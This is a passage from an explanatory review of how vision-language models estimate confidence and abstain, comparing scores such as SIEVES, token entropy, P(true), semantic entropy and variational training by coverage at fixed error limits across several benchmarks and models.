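The selector then receives the question, the image, the reasoning, the crops and the answer. It is a fine-tuned copy of Gemma 3 4B, and it outputs three scores between 0 and 1:

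- correctness, the estimated chance that the answer is right;
- localization, the estimated chance that the crops contain what the question is about;
- coherence, the estimated chance that the answer agrees with what the crops show.

The confidence score is a weighted sum:

c = 0.6 · correctness + 0.3 · localization + 0.1 · coherence.

Each score needs its own training labels. For correctness, the label is whether the answer matched the reference. For localization, Rodriguez and Rohrbach start from boxes drawn around the relevant objects and compute how much of each box lies inside the best-fitting crop:

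overlap = area of the box inside the crop / area of the box.

The label is 1 if this share, averaged over the boxes, is at least 75%. A crop that contains the whole date stamp passes, no matter how much of the surrounding carton it includes. Almost none of the crops would have passed under the usual object detection measure, which also penalizes the extra area.

The coherence label comes from another vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which checks whether the crop supports the answer. The label is 0 if the crop missed the object. Human annotators agreed with these labels on 92% of the 200 examples they checked.

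All the training answers came from Pixel-Reasoner, an open model fine-tuned to use a zoom tool, on questions about detailed photographs and financial documents. Rodriguez and Rohrbach then applied the selector without further training to answers from OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini-3-Pro, on five test sets that were also new to it:

| Test set | Questions | Format | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| V* Bench | 191 | Multiple choice | Small objects in large photographs |
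| HR-Bench-8k | 800 | Multiple choice | Fine detail in very large images, including maps and charts |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite | 1,782 | Multiple choice | Satellite images, driving, surveillance, tables, text |
| VizWiz | 4,319 | Open-ended | Blind people's questions about their own photographs |
| AdVQA | 10,000 | Open-ended | Questions that people wrote to make a model fail |

The evaluation dropped partial credit for the two open-ended sets. An answer counts as right only if it matches the most common human answer, either exactly or according to a language model. On VizWiz, 32% of the questions are unanswerable, and any reply to them counts as an error, so accuracy cannot exceed 68%.

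### Four confidence scores for Gemini-3-Pro

Rodriguez and Rohrbach compared SIEVES with three other ways of scoring the same answers. One was a correctness-only selector, which also started from Gemma 3 4B and received the same crops but was trained only on whether answers were right. The other two used a vision-language model with no training for the task. One prompted it for a confidence score from 0 to 100. The other prompted it with a yes-or-no question about whether the answer was correct and used the relative probability of "yes" as the score.

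They describe the untrained selector only as an existing vision-language model. It was probably Gemma 3 4B, which supplied confidence scores in another of their comparisons. It was not Gemini-3-Pro, because the yes-or-no version requires token probabilities, which they could not obtain from that model. The low figures in the two "untrained" columns below therefore probably reflect how poorly a small model judges Gemini-3-Pro's answers. They don't show how well Gemini-3-Pro would judge its own.

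The table gives Gemini-3-Pro's coverage with the zoom tool. For each test set, Rodriguez and Rohrbach chose the lowest risk limit at which some method exceeded about 10% coverage. The ceiling is a/(1 − r).

| Test set | Accuracy | Risk limit | Untrained, stated | Untrained, yes/no | Correctness-only | SIEVES | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* Bench | 94.3% | 5% | 88.3% | 93.5% | 40.7% | 95.0% | 99.3% |
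| HR-Bench-8k | 90.1% | 1% | 0.0% | 1.4% | 4.5% | 14.4% | 91.0% |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite | 63.2% | 5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 12.2% | 66.5% |
| VizWiz | 43.6% | 20% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.1% | 54.5% |
| AdVQA | 81.4% | 10% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 32.5% | 33.3% | 90.4% |

On every benchmark except V* Bench, even the best score allows less than 40% of the coverage that accuracy would permit. On HR-Bench-8k, it allows about a sixth.

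The HR-Bench-8k figures depend on very few errors. A coverage of 4.5% means answering 36 of the 800 questions, and a 1% error limit allows no errors in fewer than 100 answers. The correctness-only selector therefore ranked 36 correct answers ahead of its first wrong one. SIEVES answered 115 questions, so the limit allowed it one error but not two. Both results come from a single run of Gemini-3-Pro, and either could change a good deal if one or two errors were ranked differently.

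On the same test, SIEVES leads at 1% risk but not at 5%, where the untrained yes-or-no score covers 58.0% of the questions, the correctness-only selector 56.5% and SIEVES 50.9%. The correctness-only selector has the best area under the risk-coverage curve. The untrained stated confidence covers no questions at either limit. The other three scores cover many more questions at 5% than at 1%, which suggests that a few confident errors near the top of their rankings account for most of the lost coverage at 1%.

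AdVQA gives a steadier picture because it has 10,000 questions:

| Confidence score | C@1 | C@5 | C@10 | C@15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, stated | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Untrained, yes/no | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness-only | 0.0% | 0.1% | 32.5% | 79.9% |
| SIEVES | 0.1% | 6.1% | 33.3% | 78.9% |
| Ceiling | 82.2% | 85.7% | 90.4% | 95.8% |

If at most 1% of its answers may be wrong, a model that answers 81.4% of these questions correctly can answer only about ten in every 10,000. Marking errors may partly explain this low coverage. Reference answers to open-ended questions are sometimes wrong or too narrow, and if the marking rejected even 2% of good answers at random, no selector could meet the 1% limit. Errors of that size can't explain the results at 10% risk, where the best score reaches 33.3% coverage and the ceiling is 90.4%. AdVQA is also deliberately adversarial,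 so coverage is probably higher on ordinary questions.

On VizWiz, the correctness-only selector's zero coverage at the 20% risk limit exaggerates the advantage of SIEVES. For each limit, Rodriguez and Rohrbach used the version of a selector that had done best at that limit on their tuning questions. The correctness-only version they used for the 15% limit covered 4.2% of VizWiz, and those answers also meet the 20% limit. A fairer comparison at 20% is therefore 8.1% for SIEVES against at least 4.2% for the correctness-only selector.

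On MME-RealWorld-Lite, the stated confidences give zero coverage at 25% risk and 65.0% coverage at 30% risk. One would expect such a jump if most answers had the same top value, because a threshold would then have to accept all of them or none. A scale from 0 to 100 allows fine distinctions, but an untrained model may use only a few of the values.

### Whether the crops and the extra accuracy help

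Rodriguez and Rohrbach attribute part of the gain to the zoom tool's crops themselves. On AdVQA, the correctness-only selector's coverage at 10% risk rose from 15.0% to 32.5% when Gemini-3-Pro used the tool, although accuracy rose by only 1.1 points. But on MME-RealWorld-Lite, its coverage at 5% risk fell from 5.1% to 1.2% with the tool, even as accuracy improved by 2.3 points. Averaged over seven risk limits from 1% to 30%, the correctness-only selector without the tool covered 34.7% of that test's questions, compared with 32.3% for SIEVES with the tool.

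Scoring the crops separately gives a moderate improvement overall. On average across the five test sets and seven limits, SIEVES covered 53.4% of questions with Gemini-3-Pro, compared with 49.5% for the correctness-only selector. This average understates the differences at strict limits because it includes the loose limits at which Gemini-3-Pro can answer every question.

The localization score can help detect answers based on the wrong part of an image. In one VizWiz example, a blind user asked a question that could not be answered from the photograph, and o3 based its answer on a can in the background. The correctness-only selector gave the answer very high confidence, but SIEVES gave it low confidence because the crop showed the wrong can and the image was unclear.

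Comparing the same selector across the three answering models gives some idea of what accuracy contributes to coverage. Each cell shows accuracy, then coverage with SIEVES.

| Test set and risk limit | Pixel-Reasoner | o3 | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| V* Bench, 5% | 80.5%, 9.7% | 85.9%, 23.1% | 94.3%, 95.0% |
| HR-Bench-8k, 1% | 68.4%, 2.3% | 82.0%, 8.0% | 90.1%, 14.4% |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite, 5% | 51.3%, 4.0% | 58.7%, 1.7% | 63.2%, 12.2% |
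| VizWiz, 20% | 38.0%, 7.6% | 46.9%, 11.7% | 43.6%, 8.1% |
| AdVQA, 10% | 58.1%, 2.8% | 72.4%, 8.2% | 81.4%, 33.3% |

On four of the five sets, the more accurate a model was, the more questions it answered at a fixed risk. On MME-RealWorld-Lite, o3 had lower coverage than the less accurate Pixel-Reasoner, but the difference may be chance, since coverage averaged 4.0% for o3 and 5.3% for Pixel-Reasoner over separate runs, with standard deviations of almost two points. On AdVQA, coverage grew about twelvefold from Pixel-Reasoner to Gemini-3-Pro, while the ceiling grew by 40%.

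All of these coverage figures are best cases, with the threshold chosen in hindsight.

### Why V* Bench is a weak test

Three of the four scores appear to succeed in the V* Bench row, where the task was easy because Gemini-3-Pro's overall error was 5.7% and the limit was 5%. Rodriguez and Rohrbach pooled five runs of the 191 questions, giving 955 answers, about 54 of them wrong. Withholding seven of the wrong answers is enough to bring the risk under 5%, so a selector can leave the other 47 errors in place and still report 99% coverage.

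A selector that kept all the correct answers would have to remove about 45 of the 54 errors to meet a 1% risk limit. At that limit, coverage falls to 4.3% with SIEVES, 2.3% with the correctness-only selector and zero with both untrained scores, including the yes-or-no score that covered 93.5% at 5% risk.

V* Bench is also small, so differences between methods on it mean little unless they are very large. When Rodriguez and Rohrbach evaluated each run separately, the correctness-only selector's C@5 averaged 77.0% with a standard deviation of 29.5 points, but it was 40.7% on the pooled answers. Separate evaluation gives each run its own best threshold, and a run of 191 questions can meet the risk limit by luck. The untrained yes-or-no score averaged 22.9% coverage at 1% risk over separate runs, with a standard deviation of 25.2 points, and had zero coverage on the pooled answers.

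High coverage is informative only if the risk limit is well below the model's overall error. Gemini-3-Pro's error on AdVQA is 18.6%, so at a 20% limit all four scores give 100% coverage. The AdVQA table above therefore stops at 15%.

### Asking the same question five times

Another way to get a confidence score from a closed model is to ask the question several times and count how often the answers agree. Rodriguez and Rohrbach tried this with five answers per question. For o3 on V* Bench, this method reached 81.3% coverage at 5% risk, compared with 23.1% for SIEVES.

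On HR-Bench-8k, agreement also gave o3 higher average coverage over the seven risk limits (78.1% against 67.7%), but zero coverage at the 1% limit, against 8.0%. Five answers allow only five levels of agreement, so even the strictest threshold accepts every unanimous answer. Zero coverage at 1% risk therefore means that more than 1% of the unanimous answers were wrong. On those questions o3 gave the same wrong answer all five times, so comparing its answers could not reveal the error.

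The two methods can be combined by adding the SIEVES scores of all runs that gave the same answer and choosing the answer with the largest total. This raised o3's C@1 on HR-Bench-8k to 30.5%, more than twice what SIEVES achieved with single answers from the more accurate Gemini-3-Pro. The combination requires five calls to o3 and five to the selector for every question. On V* Bench, it did slightly worse for o3 than agreement alone.

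A more elaborate method, ReCoVERR, asks up to 100 further questions about the image to gather evidence for an answer. Rodriguez and Rohrbach ran it on Pixel-Reasoner's answers, with Gemma supplying the confidence scores. This extra checking by the same models raised average coverage on V* Bench from 42.9% to 54.5% but lowered it on the other four sets, including a drop from 11.8% to 0.3% on MME-RealWorld-Lite.

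### What 2026 studies report for other models

Other recent studies of vision-language models report calibration, a few points on the risk-coverage curve, or accuracy alone. None of those discussed here covers the GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4 families, so the newest models' coverage at strict error limits is unknown from this evidence.

*Cheap When Confident*, which tested models on geometry questions with diagrams, comes closest to a controlled comparison. Claude and Pixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, had nearly the same accuracy, between 67% and 69%, but Claude's average confidence on wrong answers was 0.70 and Pixtral's was 0.94. When Claude answered only the 60% of questions on which it was most confident, 80% of its answers were right, and at 40% coverage 86% were. If Claude had been more confident in every right answer than in any wrong one, it would have made no errors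 at either level, since both are below its accuracy.

Pixtral gave 63% of its answers the same top confidence value, so any confidence threshold leaves it answering either at least 63% of the questions or none. The accuracy of the answers it gave never exceeded 75%, so its coverage is zero at every risk limit below 25%. A leaderboard would place Pixtral and Claude side by side, but Claude's risk is 14% at 40% coverage, which is still far above 1%.

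Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *WorldVQA*, published figures on how often models decline to answer. Their benchmark has 3,500 questions that ask for the exact name of something in a picture, such as the breed of a dog. "Dog" counts as wrong. They report the share of questions each model did not attempt and the accuracy on the rest:

| Model | Accuracy | Not attempted | Correct when attempted |
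|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.4% | 0.6% | 47.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.3% | 2.1% | 47.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36.8% | 3.4% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.0% | 5.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.5% | 16.3% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 23.5% | 0.0% | 23.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro was wrong on more than half of the questions and declined fewer than one in a hundred. GPT-5.1 declined the most questions of these six models, which Zhou and colleagues interpret as a cautious strategy of answering only when certain. That seems too generous, because 71% of the answers it gave were wrong. Each row is a single point on a risk-coverage curve, at the model's default level of caution. It does not show how low the risk could go if the user asked the model to answer fewer questions.

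Moonshot AI, which built the benchmark and makes Kimi, also asked the models how confident they were. *Introducing WorldVQA* reports that most models stated 90% to 100% confidence for most of their answers. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest expected calibration error, at 37.9%. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence was about 85%, although it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

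Part of that gap comes from how Zhou and colleagues chose the questions. They discarded those that five leading models all answered correctly, removed some of the other easy ones and kept many that none of the five could answer. Selecting for failure lowers accuracy without necessarily lowering confidence, so a model that was well calibrated on ordinary pictures could look overconfident here. *When Seeing Is Not Enough* (2026) raises a related problem after testing models including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on visual grounding, which means linking words to what an image shows. Less accurate models tend to have larger gaps between confidence and accuracy, even when their confidence follows a similar pattern. The paper therefore relies mainly on calibration plots, which show accuracy at each level of confidence, and less on a single error figure.

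Even an extreme calibration error may not show how well a model's confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,000 questions from VQA v2. The model was right 55.6% of the time, but its mean confidence was 0.999. Every answer had a confidence of at least 0.9, so a threshold of 0.9 would have let every error through. The paper concludes that the score carries no usable signal for filtering answers, and notes that the way it combined token probabilities over short answers may be partly responsible. That conclusion also needs a test of ranking, because scores of 0.9990 and 0.9999 fall into the same group in the calibration error calculation but could still put correct answers ahead of wrong ones.

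For text, there is somewhat more evidence on recent models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) prompted them for probabilities on multiple-choice questions and graded these with the Brier score, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored best, at 0.103, and was if anything underconfident. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored worst of those shown, at 0.367. Two models did better than the human tester. Larger models and more reasoning generally helped, but newer models were not always better calibrated. The benchmark does not yet include images, so it can't be used to tell whether the overconfidence on WorldVQA comes from vision or from the choice of questions.

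Elsewhere, published results give only accuracy. WorldBench, a benchmark of image questions that were rewritten until leading models failed them, reports accuracy in seven domains and an average. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest average at 64.0%, followed among the large American developers by GPT-5.4 at 58.2% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 53.7%. These figures give only upper limits for C@1, of 64.6%, 58.8% and 54.2% respectively, so Claude Opus 4.7 could still have the highest actual C@1 of the three.

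## Does the shortfall come from the model or from its confidence score?

A model may cover far fewer questions than its accuracy would allow for either of two reasons. It may contain no sign that a particular answer is wrong, in which case no score computed from the model can help, or it may contain a sign that the score doesn't reflect. Researchers can partly separate these explanations by trying several scores on the same model, and the same score on models of equal accuracy.

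### Five ways to compute a confidence score

**Token probability and entropy.** A vision-language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The simplest confidence score multiplies the probabilities of the L tokens in the answer:

P(answer) = p₁ · p₂ · … · p_L

Every extra token lowers this product, so long answers look less certain than short ones. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) also tests perplexity, which corrects for length by averaging over the tokens. *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) warns that a score can appear to detect uncertainty when it mostly reflects the answer's length.

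Entropy also takes the alternatives into account. At each step it is

H = −Σ p(v) · ln p(v),

where the sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary. Suppose a model reading the date on a milk carton has written "march" and gives "12" a probability of 0.55, "2" a probability of 0.35 and "17" a probability of 0.10. The entropy is 0.93. If "12" had 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each, it would be 0.11.

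Developers often run models at a low sampling temperature, which can hide this difference by exaggerating the lead of the most probable token. At a temperature of 0.1, the probabilities 0.55 and 0.35 become about 0.99 and 0.01, and the entropy drops from 0.93 to 0.06.

The prompt can ask the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100%. This works with any model, including those whose developers don't disclose token probabilities, and needs no extra computation.

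**P(true).** Here the model sees the question and its own answer, and a prompt asks whether the answer is true or false. The score is the probability of "true" as a share of the two options:

P(true) = p("true") / (p("true") + p("false"))

The confidence score uses the probability rather than the written reply, so it can take any value between 0 and 1. Computing it requires access to token probabilities and one more run of the model.

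**Semantic entropy** measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning. The model answers the question several times, usually ten, at a higher temperature. A language model then groups the answers that imply each other, so "march 12" and "12th of March" go in the same group. The score is the entropy over the groups. If nine answers mean 12 March and one means 2 March, the entropy is 0.33 when each answer counts equally. An even split between the two dates gives 0.69. A variant called kernel language entropy replaces the groups with graded links between answers, which helps when answers agree only in part.

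**Variational Bayesian training.** The four scores above take the trained model as given, as do the separate selectors that Whitehead and colleagues and Rodriguez and Rohrbach trained. Variational training changes the model itself. Ordinary training finds one value for each of the network's weights, whereas variational training finds a mean and a variance for each. To answer a question, a program draws a set of weights from these distributions, runs the model, and repeats this many times. Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction*, use 64 draws and the score

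c = μ − σ,

where μ is the mean probability of the leading answer over the draws and σ is its standard deviation. An answer whose probability changes a lot from draw to draw therefore loses confidence. In one of their examples, nine slices had been cut and the model answered "1". After ordinary training its confidence was 0.987. The variationally trained model gave the same wrong answer, but its confidence was at most 0.59, below the threshold, so it abstained.

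### Which score ranks best depends on the length of the answer

In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026) compared scores of the first four kinds on twelve open-weight models from the InternVL and Qwen-VL series, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The five benchmarks range from multiple-choice science questions to requests for several sentences about a picture, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer matched the reference. The table gives AUROC, averaged over the models, and coverage at 20% risk. "Highest entropy" is the entropy of the most uncertain token in the answer.

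| Confidence score | Runs of the model | AUROC, short answers | AUROC, one sentence | AUROC, long answers | C@20, all benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 1 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 28% |
| Highest entropy, temperature 0.1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 22% |
| Highest entropy, temperature 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 36% |
| P(true) | 2 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 45% |
| Semantic entropy | 11 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 41% |
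| Kernel language entropy | 11 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 46% |

On short answers, a second run at temperature 1 raised the AUROC of token entropy from 0.62 to 0.75, almost matching the best method with a fraction of the compute. On long answers, token entropy was close to useless, probably because one uncertain word has little to do with whether a whole paragraph is right.

Seifi and colleagues isolated the effect of length by asking the models the same 218 questions twice, once for a brief answer and once for a detailed one. Accuracy hardly changed (55.4% for brief answers and 54.6% for detailed ones). But coverage at 20% risk fell from 38% to 6% when the confidence score was the highest entropy at temperature 1, and rose from 25% to 34% when the score was P(true). Since accuracy was so similar, most of the change in coverage must come from how well each score suited the form of the answer.

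The models' stated confidence was among the weakest scores. Models gave no usable number in 9.6% of replies, and in 80.7% of the rest they gave the maximum, whether the answer was right or wrong. Larger models were not reliably better. The share at the maximum was 72.4% for InternVL3.5-2B and 88.6% for InternVL3.5-38B.

### More accurate models cover more questions

So far the confidence score seems to be the main cause of the shortfall, but the comparison between models supports a different conclusion. That comparison is also the best available evidence for ranking models by accuracy. The next table averages three scores for each model: P(true), the highest entropy at temperature 1, and kernel language entropy. The ceiling is the coverage that perfect ordering would allow, calculated as accuracy divided by 0.8. It is slightly too high for the best models because coverage on a single benchmark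 cannot exceed 100%.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | C@20 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 48.0% | 0.67 | 20% | 60% |
| InternVL2-2B | 49.5% | 0.68 | 32% | 62% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 54.4% | 0.68 | 28% | 68% |
| InternVL2-8B | 57.3% | 0.72 | 36% | 72% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 57.8% | 0.70 | 36% | 72% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 61.2% | 0.71 | 44% | 77% |
| InternVL2-26B | 62.9% | 0.73 | 46% | 79% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65.8% | 0.69 | 44% | 82% |
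| InternVL3.5-8B | 67.4% | 0.72 | 52% | 84% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 67.7% | 0.75 | 58% | 85% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 69.1% | 0.69 | 48% | 86% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 70.7% | 0.71 | 61% | 88% |

AUROC stays between 0.67 and 0.75 across these models, while coverage ranges from 20% to 61%. Accuracy correlates more strongly with coverage (Spearman correlation about 0.96) than with AUROC (about 0.55), so someone who chose among the models by accuracy alone would usually have picked the one that could answer more questions at 20% risk. Seifi and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters most for coverage and the choice of confidence score matters most for ranking.

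Azad, Hossain and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view with a different method in *The Art of Saying "Maybe"*: "models that know more also know better what they don't know." They tested 18 vision-language models with conformal prediction, in which a model gives a set of possible answers to each question. A threshold fitted on other questions makes the sets large enough to contain the right answer about 90% of the time, and smaller sets count as better. InternVL3-8B, which was 56.8% accurate, needed an average of 3.7 answers per question, while LLaVA-1.5-7B, which was 32.4% accurate, needed 4.9.

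However, set size is poor evidence of how well a model can abstain, because it depends directly on accuracy. Model A, the imaginary stock-market model with 95% accuracy and constant confidence, could meet the 90% target with the smallest possible sets, even though its confidence score gives no basis for choosing which predictions to withhold.

### Why a 20% limit favours accuracy

When the limit is loose, higher accuracy directly increases coverage, because a more accurate model has fewer errors to filter out. Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-38B both have an AUROC of 0.71, but InternVL3.5-38B is 9.5 points more accurate and its coverage is 17 points higher.

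A simple calculation shows how much the limit matters. Suppose the confidence scores of a model's correct answers follow a bell curve, and those of its wrong answers follow a lower one of the same width. The distance between the curves fixes the AUROC, and accuracy then determines coverage:

| Accuracy | AUROC | C@20 | C@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.71 | 11% | 0% |
| 70% | 0.71 | 63% | 0% |
| 90% | 0.71 | 100% | 1% |
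| 70% | 0.85 | 83% | 5% |
| 90% | 0.85 | 100% | 32% |

If the ranking stays the same, raising accuracy from 50% to 70% multiplies C@20 by more than five. At a 1% error limit, even 90% accuracy gives almost no coverage unless the ranking improves too. Real scores don't follow neat bell curves, and coverage at 1% depends heavily on the shape of their upper ends. Still, Seifi and colleagues report coverage only at 20%, so their result can't be applied to users who need errors to be rare.

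Two of their benchmarks show the effect of the limit. On ScienceQA, the average model was right 84.9% of the time, so its error rate was below 20% and it could answer everything without a confidence score. On MMMU, which has college-level questions, average accuracy was 45.8% and no confidence score reached more than 20% coverage, although the ceiling was 57%.

Even at this loose limit, much of the possible coverage is missing. The best confidence score for each answer length reached 51% coverage on short answers, 65% on single sentences and 36% on long ones. These figures are between 52% and 76% of the coverage that perfect ordering would give at the same accuracy. Seifi and colleagues attribute the missing coverage to confidently wrong answers and name better ranking as the way to recover it.

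### One model with three scores

The table of twelve models contains a clear exception to the rule. Qwen3-VL-32B is more accurate than Qwen2-VL-72B (69.1% against 67.7%) but covers ten points fewer questions. Separating the three scores explains much of this:

| Model | C@20, highest entropy | C@20, kernel language entropy | C@20, P(true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 46% | 65% | 64% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 40% | 45% | 61% |

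If each model uses its best confidence score, the difference shrinks to four points. For Qwen3-VL-32B, switching from entropy to P(true) raised coverage by 21 points without changing any answers. The model evidently had usable information about its errors that disagreement among its sampled answers did not capture.

P(true) is also the only score in the study whose ranking clearly improved with model size. Its AUROC averaged 0.66 for models with 2 billion parameters, 0.71 for those with 7 or 8 billion and 0.75 for the largest, while the AUROC of the other two scores stayed flat. Averaging the three scores partly hides this improvement. This evidence suggests that larger models contain more information about their own mistakes, but only some scores capture it.

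Seifi and colleagues combined scores in a system that chose between entropy and P(true) based on answer length, and also flagged any question to which the model replied "unknown" when a prompt allowed it to. AUROC rose to 0.79, from 0.74 for the best single score, but coverage rose only from 46% to 48%. Presumably, the threshold already excluded most of the extra errors the system caught.

A model can become more accurate while its confidence score gets worse at ranking its answers. Welch and colleagues compared models with and without step-by-step reasoning. They measured ranking as the improvement over rejecting answers at random, divided by the improvement that a perfect ranking would bring, which is largely independent of accuracy. Reasoning usually made the models more accurate but made token probabilities worse at ranking their answers. Ranking by agreement among sampled answers did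 not get worse and often improved. A developer who turned on reasoning and kept using token probabilities as the confidence score could therefore raise a model's leaderboard score while making it worse at abstaining.

### Medical images, where ranking did follow accuracy

Accuracy plays a larger role in a clinical study. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (Fazla, Testoni and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 1,680 multiple-choice questions about medical images, 210 for each of eight image types, and computed eight confidence scores for each model. The most accurate model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, was right 69.3% of the time on MRI scans but only 32% to 34% of the time on endoscopy images and microscope slides of tissue. Its confidence scores also ranked answers best on MRI scans. On the two weakest types, AUROC was below 0.60 for nearly every score, not far from chance, so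 a doctor would get the least useful warnings on the images where the model makes the most mistakes.

The pattern also appears between models. Across the twelve models, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC is about 0.76 when the confidence score is the probability of the chosen option, which was usually the best score for ranking answers. That is stronger than in Seifi and colleagues' study. Guessing may be the reason. The questions had two to five options and the models' overall accuracy was between 34% and 47%, so many of their correct answers were probably lucky guesses, which a confidence score can't separate from unlucky ones. Once most correct answers rest on knowledge, further gains in accuracy may improve the ranking less.

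In these results, accuracy is only loosely related to how well the confidence score ranks right answers above wrong ones. MedGemma-27B, which Google trained for medical use, and LLaVA-v1.6-34B, a general model, had nearly the same accuracy (39.3% and 39.0%), but their AUROCs were 0.55 and 0.67. Molmo-7B's score tended to rank answers worse on the image types where the model was more accurate, though a correlation over eight types is weak evidence.

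Fazla and colleagues then replaced the correct option in each question with "None of the options is correct", which became the right answer. Accuracy fell by 12 to 33 points, depending on the model, but average uncertainty rarely rose to match. The models picked wrong options about as confidently as they had picked right ones. So a confidence score that tracks accuracy across image types can still fail to reflect a sharp drop in accuracy that has a different cause.

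The original scores gave some warning of later errors. Among the questions that Qwen2.5-VL-72B first answered correctly, those with higher uncertainty were more likely to go wrong after the change, with an AUROC of up to 0.65. The AUROC reached 0.80 when the researchers only added the "none" option and kept the correct one.

### Equal accuracy with rising, flat and falling curves

*Cheap When Confident* gives the clearest example of two vision-language models, Claude Haiku and Pixtral-12B, with the same accuracy but very different confidence. The study also tried four rounds of feedback in the prompt, which made no detectable difference whether the feedback was guided by the models' confidence or by checked answers. But the study used only 40 questions. At 40% coverage that leaves 16 answers, so a single answer changes the accuracy by about six points.

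A larger comparison comes from outside image tasks. Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, gave 20 language models 524 items from a battery of cognitive tests on topics such as learning, attention and social reasoning. After each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet on it. The two choices together give a confidence score with four levels. Pairs of models with almost the same accuracy came out very differently:

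| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 94.3% | 0.587 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3% | 0.522 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.7% | 0.717 |
| Qwen 80B Think | 92.6% | 0.518 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.7% | 0.615 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.3% | 0.031 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose to 98.7% on the 30% of items where it was most confident. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy stayed flat as coverage fell. It kept 96.6% of its answers, and the ones it withdrew were right just as often. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell with coverage, to 11.3% on the 10% of items where it was most confident.

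DeepSeek-R1 is the most revealing case because its failure cannot be due to a lack of knowledge. It withdrew about 82% of its answers, and 98.6% of those were right, compared with only 25.3% of the answers it kept. The score separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, but with the wrong sign. Reversing it would give an AUROC of 0.969, far better than any other model in the study. Perhaps DeepSeek-R1 misinterpreted what keeping an answer meant.

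These results have limits beyond the lack of images. Models this accurate make few errors, about 30 each for GLM-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the AUROC values are imprecise. With only four levels of confidence, many answers tie, and the curves depend partly on the arbitrary order of tied answers. AUROC can also vary widely for the same model across different kinds of items. Cacioli measured values from 0.485 to 0.965 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 across the six groups of tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro's flat curve shows only that these two questions failed to draw out useful confidence, so P(true) or repeated sampling might still work.

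### Changing the training but not the accuracy

Comparisons between models leave open whether some other difference explains the result. Wieczorek and colleagues avoid much of this problem by training the same architectures in two ways on VQA v2, the benchmark Whitehead and colleagues used in 2022. They report coverage at 1% risk, a much stricter limit than 20%. Averaging over many runs might help by itself, so they also tested dropout, which randomly switches off parts of an ordinarily trained network in each of 64 runs.

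| Model | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, variational | C@1, ordinary | C@1, ordinary with dropout | C@1, variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | 69.3% | 69.7% | 10.6% | 16.6% | 19.7% |
| BEiT-3 base | 73.6% | 73.8% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 24.7% |
| BEiT-3 large | 78.6% | 78.9% | 32.2% | 34.5% | 37.1% |

Variational training changed accuracy by less than half a point but nearly doubled ViLT's coverage. An accuracy leaderboard would show almost none of this improvement. It would also put the ordinary BEiT-3 base four points ahead of the variational ViLT, which could answer slightly more questions at 1% risk.

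Most of the benefit came from the training and the averaging. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean probability added only about one point of coverage for BEiT-3 large and less for the other two models. ViLT still got part of the gain from a single run using only the mean weights, with a C@1 of 13.3%.

The same table also contains good evidence that choosing a stronger model can help at a strict limit, although accuracy alone does not show by how much. With ordinary training, moving from ViLT to BEiT-3 large raised accuracy by 9.3 points and tripled C@1, a larger gain than variational training gave any model. The ceiling rose by only about nine points, so BEiT-3 large must also have ranked its most confident answers better. In 2022, by contrast, moving from Pythia to CLIP-ViL raised accuracy but added little coverage when the models' own probabilities were used as the confidence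 score.

These are fairly small models that choose from a fixed list of 3,129 answers, and nobody has shown that variational training works as well for the largest vision-language models. Variational training also leaves most of the shortfall. The variational BEiT-3 large answered 37.1% of the questions at 1% risk, while its accuracy would allow nearly 80%.

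## Why do strong models make confident errors about images?

Better confidence scores and better training recover only part of the missing coverage, because some wrong answers still score as high in confidence as correct ones. Studies from 2026 point to two main causes. A model may misperceive the image and then reason correctly from that mistake. Or it may answer from the question's wording and general knowledge, so its confidence reflects the text rather than the image.

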